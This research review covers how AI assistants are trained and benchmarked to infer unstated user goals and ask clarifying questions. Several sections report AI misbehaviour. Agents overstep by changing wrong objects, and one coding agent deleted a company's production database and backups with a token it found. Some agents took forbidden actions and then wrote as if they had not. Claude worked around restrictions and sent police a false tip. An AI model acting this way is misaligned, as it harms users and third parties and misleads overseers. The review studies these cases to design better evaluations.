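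A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly failed at this, even after adjustments. The assistant built at most 7% of the house. Its early attempts to place blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position, what the user will do next, how good the current situation is, and which action looks promising. The assistant uses these estimates to search through simulated sequences of its own and the user's actions, and picks a good next action. After each round of games, the network learns from the actions the search favoured, the real plans and what the users did.

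The researchers compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, the way code-completion programs learn from existing code. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The simulated user in all these tests combined planning with imitation of five real people.

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions the user needed |
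|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitates builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated the expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself.

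The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the recordings of the expert covered only nine games, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human preferences, because it is hard to judge a Minecraft move on its own.

They propose training language models in the same way. The messages would be the moves, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real chats, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the assistant can't see. Because the score would depend on the hidden goal, the assistant would gain by asking about it.

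Researchers have since tried parts of this. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that nobody had applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and proposes a version that keeps a list of possible goals in words and revises it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also uses an assistance game, but its agent reasons when the request arrives, without training. In a household planning test, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%.

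Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closest to the training itself in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although they present their work as a test of simulated users. Their assistant talks to a simulated user with a hidden aim, and the conversation is scored by judges who know that aim. They train the assistant with ordinary reinforcement learning, without AssistanceZero's planning. How well it worked with real people depended on which simulated user it had trained with.

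### How the training can fail

An assistant can learn the habits of its simulated user instead of learning to help people. Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a language model told to act as a user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained version, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

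During training, the judges' average score for the first assistant's conversations with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but it scored only 72.9 with the more realistic user. Using a larger model to play the user made no clear difference unless that model had learned from real messages. These results cast some doubt on gains measured only with role-played users. CollabLLM also trained its assistant with a role-played user, but that assistant did help real people, perhaps because it was larger or had a different reward.

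A simulated user can also give wrong answers. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, Qwen2.5-3B gave an answer consistent with its assigned intention only once. Qwen2.5-7B did so in all eight, and the assistant trained with it scored 0.783.

An assistant can learn to ask vague questions if the simulated user it trains with is too helpful. If the user answers "Could you tell me more?" with the months, the data source and the recipients, the assistant has no reason to ask about each one. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues told theirs to answer a vague question by asking what information the assistant needed. Their models sometimes restated the request instead of asking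 a question, or asked one and then answered it without waiting for the user.

If training doesn't penalise questions, an assistant may learn to ask about everything, since an extra answer from the user seldom lowers its score. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues favour answering when asking and answering score equally, Wu and colleagues penalise the amount of text, and Li and colleagues penalise questions about clear requests.

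None of these penalties fully measures the work that a question gives the user. An assistant rewarded for the right report could ask the manager which quarter the last four reports covered instead of opening them. A penalty on the amount of text would barely discourage this, because the question and answer are short even if the manager has to spend ten minutes finding the files. The strict simulated users don't reveal the problem either, because the answer is already in their prompt.

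A builder could instead deduct points according to how much of the user's time each error or question is estimated to take. In the report job, the assistant would lose 60 points for using the wrong quarter, 2 for an ordinary question and 10 for one that makes the manager search for the answer. It would lose almost no points for opening the old reports, so it would learn to look there first and to ask only if the chance of error was still above 3.3%. The estimates should come from real users. The largest language model that these studies trained to ask had 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same training would improve today's leading models.

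## Testing whether an assistant finds the right task

An assistant that completes 45% of its tasks may misread half of all requests and correctly complete 90% of the rest, or it may misread 10% and fail at half of the rest. In the first case it needs to ask more questions, and in the second it needs to get better at carrying out the tasks.

A builder can estimate the difference by running each job twice, once with the manager's short request and once with every detail filled in. If the assistant succeeds on 45% of the short versions and 90% of the full ones, it found the right task in about half of the short ones (0.45 / 0.90). This assumes that the work is equally hard in both versions, and it gives only an average. To see what went wrong in a particular run, a test needs four things:

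- A hidden specification. The tester writes down what the manager wants, such as August to October from the closed accounts, and keeps it from the assistant.
- A user who can answer. Without one, asking always looks like a failure, as it did for some agents in *AM-Bench*.
- Matched cases in which asking is unnecessary, such as the same request in a company whose fiscal year starts on 1 January. Otherwise an assistant could get full marks by asking about everything.
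- A record of side effects. A correct report in the manager's inbox doesn't show whether the assistant also changed the ledger.

*LHAW* and *Ambig-SWE* hide details and supply a simulated user, but they judge agents mainly by the finished work. Three benchmarks from July 2026 measure different parts of what this leaves out.

### Identifying the task without doing it

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a model can find out what the user has in mind, not whether it can then do the work. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. Here the assistant sees the conversation, but not the user's true task or how far the user has got in putting it into words.

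Each test starts from a complete task description, which a language model rewrites as a request at one of three levels of vagueness. For a toy excavator, the vaguest request was "I need something to keep him busy", while the most concrete mentioned a little kid who loves construction vehicles. A simulated user who has the full description then answers the assistant for up to 15 turns. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, only one of which is correct. The assistant succeeds if it ranks the correct task first when it decides to start work. A random guess would succeed 6.7% of the time.

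The tasks were Amazon purchases, professional work from the GDPval benchmark, and computer tasks from Terminal-Bench. The table shows how often 14 models identified the right task from the vaguest requests.

| Setting | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 8.0% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 53.9% (Qwen3.5-35B) |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 9.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 40.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
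| Computer tasks | 32.2% | 7.1% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 61.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The shopping results are the best argument for a separate test. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on ordinary shopping questions that left nothing out, so those scores would not have predicted which models could work out what a customer wanted. In the other two settings, models that were better at doing the task were usually also better at identifying it, but that ability explained at most half of the differences in identifying it.

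Some models started work very early. GPT-5.4 started after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, depending on the setting, while the Claude and Gemini models took 3.7 to 5.9. But longer conversations didn't guarantee better results. Qwen3.5-9B took more than six turns but identified the right product only 15.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.4.

The paper's abstract compares scores of 22% to 32% for models with 48% for people, but these scores come from different tests. Fifty people took the assistant's place for only five products, and the simulated user gave them the most concrete kind of request. On the same requests, the typical model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. People's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance because there were so few conversations. People beat every model on three of the products and lost to some models on the other two.

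People's lead over the typical model is more convincing, and a follow-up experiment suggests that the models fell behind because they didn't ask the questions that would have led them to the right conclusion. When the models read people's conversations instead of their own, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%.

Further training helped a little. On the vaguest shopping requests, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 15.2% to 19.6% after training on examples and to 23.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a bigger effect on its confidence. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%, while the share in which it was unsure and wrong rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. These figures describe the moment when the model had decided to start, and an unsure assistant is safer only if it keeps asking.

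Dai and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so their results provide little evidence about agents that think at length before they act. It is hard to guess even which way longer reasoning would change the results. It might help an agent notice gaps in a request, but the reasoning agents described earlier asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

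### Acting on the wrong object

An assistant that misreads a request does damage only when it acts. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents act and then checked what the agents had changed. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each task is worded in 32 ways, for 2,208 requests in all. Within a task, the system and the correct action stay the same, but the wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system.

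A program compares the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the user's intended action on the right object and did nothing more. It crosses a boundary if the agent changed a wrong object or did more than the task required. The researchers tested three models in the harness OpenCode and tested two of them again in their makers' own harnesses.

| Agent | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, as a share of runs that acted | Asked a question |
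|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's introduction describes the higher range correctly, but its abstract presents it as a share of all runs. Every run with an action counts as either a safe success or a crossing, so dividing the crossing rate by the sum of those two rates gives the higher range. The paper also has a column for runs that changed nothing, but including it brings the totals well above 100%.

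DeepSeek-v4 would rank first on a leaderboard of completed tasks. It had the most safe successes but also the most crossings, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

Vagueness about the object reduced safety the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the wording named the object exactly, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". About a third of these runs were unsafe even with an exact name, so agents also overstep for other reasons, including vagueness about the action.

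Signs of greater danger barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained to 64.0% when it would spread. Under the rule for asking, greater danger should have prompted more questions. Claude Code asked slightly more often in the dangerous cases (47.1% against 42.0%), but the paper treats its rate as flat. The danger appeared only in the wording, so agents might respond more to signs of it in the system itself.

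The harness also affected how often the model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it. An evaluator should therefore test the whole product, because results for the same model in another harness may not apply.

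These agents ran without permission prompts, and two of the three were small models from late 2025. Larger models can make the same kind of mistake in real use. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that it also deleted the backups stored with the database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

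The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* gives Crane's account of the cause. The agent found a mismatch in some login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had come across, and nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token allowed deletions. The company eventually recovered the data. The Verge advises some scepticism about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot's description of what it did.

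Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that didn't confine the agent to the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. A tighter instruction might have helped, but few users would think to forbid deleting a live database when asking for something else. Crane also blamed Cursor and Railway, and a token with fewer permissions would have prevented the loss regardless of the instruction. This run might even have passed a test that checked only whether the credentials now matched.

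### Pairs in which the agent should and should not act

An agent that never acted would cross no boundaries. To catch such agents, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. In the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools means it should refuse or ask. For example, a user wants a briefing based on a policy document approved in 2024. In the second version, the file gives the year as 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

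An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 25% on average. The table shows three of the 17 models and the average of all 17.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
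| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, perform equally well overall but would need different improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro should hold back more often, while Opus 4.7 was already slightly better at holding back than at doing the work. The Claude and Gemini families got better at holding back from one version to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at holding back.

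When a problem appeared only during the task, agents usually failed because they ignored it. In 74% of these failures, a tool's output had shown the evidence before the agent went ahead. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it took the forbidden action and then wrote as if it had not. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A grader who read only the final message would often pass such a run, so the evaluator also needs a log of the agent's actions.

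As in UnderSpecBench, agents were not more careful when the stakes were higher. They held back in 58.5% of cases where acting would change something and 61.8% of cases where they only had to report information.

The benchmark treats a refusal and a question as equally good, and nobody answers the question, so it can't show whether an agent asks the right question or would use the answer. A language model wrote the tasks, but three people checked a sample and judged 94% to 98% of those tasks well designed.

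### What agents do in real use

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. They cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions that MarketNews reproduces. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

Accounts of this finding make two different comparisons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. Others say that it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Both are correct, although the second looks like a misreading of the first. A summary that appears to be Anthropic's own, reproduced by CFA UK, uses the second. Together, the two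 comparisons imply that Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

Most of Claude's stops had little to do with vague requests. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons: offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). If the 13% also holds for the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns on those tasks. Some choices between approaches probably also settled what the user wanted. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), which suggests Claude hadn't asked about some gaps.

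These figures can't show whether Claude asked at the right times, because nobody recorded what each user wanted. The interruption rate is also a poor measure of mistakes because it depends on how people supervise. New users often approve each action, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reproduces, Anthropic attributes a wider trend toward autonomy to a combination of factors, including some it hadn't identified. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude might have become better at finding the right task, but better programming would produce the same result.

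In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases from its tests and internal use in which Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude also submitted real forms on websites (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

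The instructions had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

These cases don't show how often Claude does such things, because there is no total number of runs to compare them with. They are compatible with the February figures, since a model can ask many questions while someone is at the keyboard and still press on when it meets an obstacle in an automated run. Evaluators should therefore test both situations, using a closed copy of the web. The false tip reached a real police force, which called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations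 until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Most tests of clarification use simulated users because real ones are expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

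The simulated users made the agent's job easier. They volunteered more details than people did, stayed polite and complained less. A user who supplies a missing detail unprompted removes the difficulty that a test of goal inference should measure. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Telling one model how people behave made some of its habits more lifelike, but its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

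Participants also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring. Of the conversations scored as failures, they judged 70.6% successful, and of those scored as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. They couldn't always see what the agent had done in the database, so they weren't necessarily right. An evaluator would do best to report both the automatic scores and the participants' judgments.

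The choice of simulated user alone can change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. Success on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people in several countries try 18 tasks, chosen so that success with a simulated user averaged 50%. Success with participants in the United States averaged 45.2%, but the two averages were close partly because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated conversation had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated conversations had succeeded. Some of the difference on the tasks that always failed in simulation may be luck, since the researchers chose them after just five failures each.

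The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6%. The simulated user was a less accurate stand-in for AAVE speakers. Testing with only one simulated user would miss these differences between the groups.

Dai and colleagues had more encouraging results when they compared their simulated user with real people playing the shopper. Three assistants identified the right product in 40.9% of conversations with people and 42.0% with the simulated user. But these people already knew what they wanted, so the comparison supports the simulated user only for concrete requests. The headline figures of 22% to 32% come from the vaguest requests, for which nobody has checked the simulated user against real people.

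Existing methods for checking simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real work sessions with simulated users and planted ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements or approving broken work. Four methods detected six, five, six and none of the ten. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

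One method for evaluating simulated users checks whether they rank agents as a trusted reference does, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. The method caught all ten faults it was tested on, but the researchers who developed it had also designed the faults. When they applied it to six simulated users, none came first on all three checks.

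### A procedure for evaluators

For an assistant that prepares reports, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real requests and write a hidden specification for each. Note every missing detail and estimate how many minutes a wrong guess would waste.
2. Make four versions of each job. In the first, the request contains the detail. In the second, the assistant can find it in the files. In the third, only the user knows it. In the fourth, it makes no difference to the result.
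3. Run every version several times in an isolated copy of the office systems, using the harness that the real assistant will use. Log every change and message.
4. Have at least two different models play the user. They should answer specific questions truthfully and volunteer nothing. Plant a few faults, such as a user with the wrong goal, to see whether the checks catch them.
5. For each run, record which task the assistant worked on before judging how well it did the work. The dates in its first database query are better evidence than its own explanation.
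6. Repeat a smaller set with real users, covering easy and hard jobs and different kinds of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

The evaluator should then report these measures separately:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Right task | Share of runs in which the assistant worked on what the user wanted, however well it did so |
| Execution | Share of those runs with a correct result |
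| Under-asking | Share of runs in which only the user knew an important detail and the assistant didn't ask |
| Over-asking | Share of runs in which the assistant asked although the answer was in the request or files, or made no difference |
| Burden | Questions per run, minutes per answer, and how much of the work was done before the first question |
| Boundary crossings | Share of all runs, and share of runs that acted, with a wrong or excessive change |

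A hundred runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a rate near 50%, and halving that takes about 400 runs. Repeated runs of the same job add less information than new jobs do.

To choose between assistants, the evaluator can convert their mistakes and questions into minutes of the user's time. Suppose choosing the wrong quarter wastes 60 minutes, each question takes 2, and an assistant that doesn't ask about an ambiguous request guesses wrong 25% of the time. The table compares three assistants by average minutes lost per job.

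| Assistant | Half of requests ambiguous | One in ten ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always asks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Asks about 90% of ambiguous requests and 30% of clear ones | 1.95 | 0.87 |

In a test where half of the requests are ambiguous, the selective assistant looks hardly better than one that always asks for clarification. If only one in ten requests is ambiguous in the office where the assistant is used, the selective assistant loses less than half as much time as the one that always asks, and always asking becomes worse than never asking. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate how common ambiguous requests are in real work and weight the test results to match.
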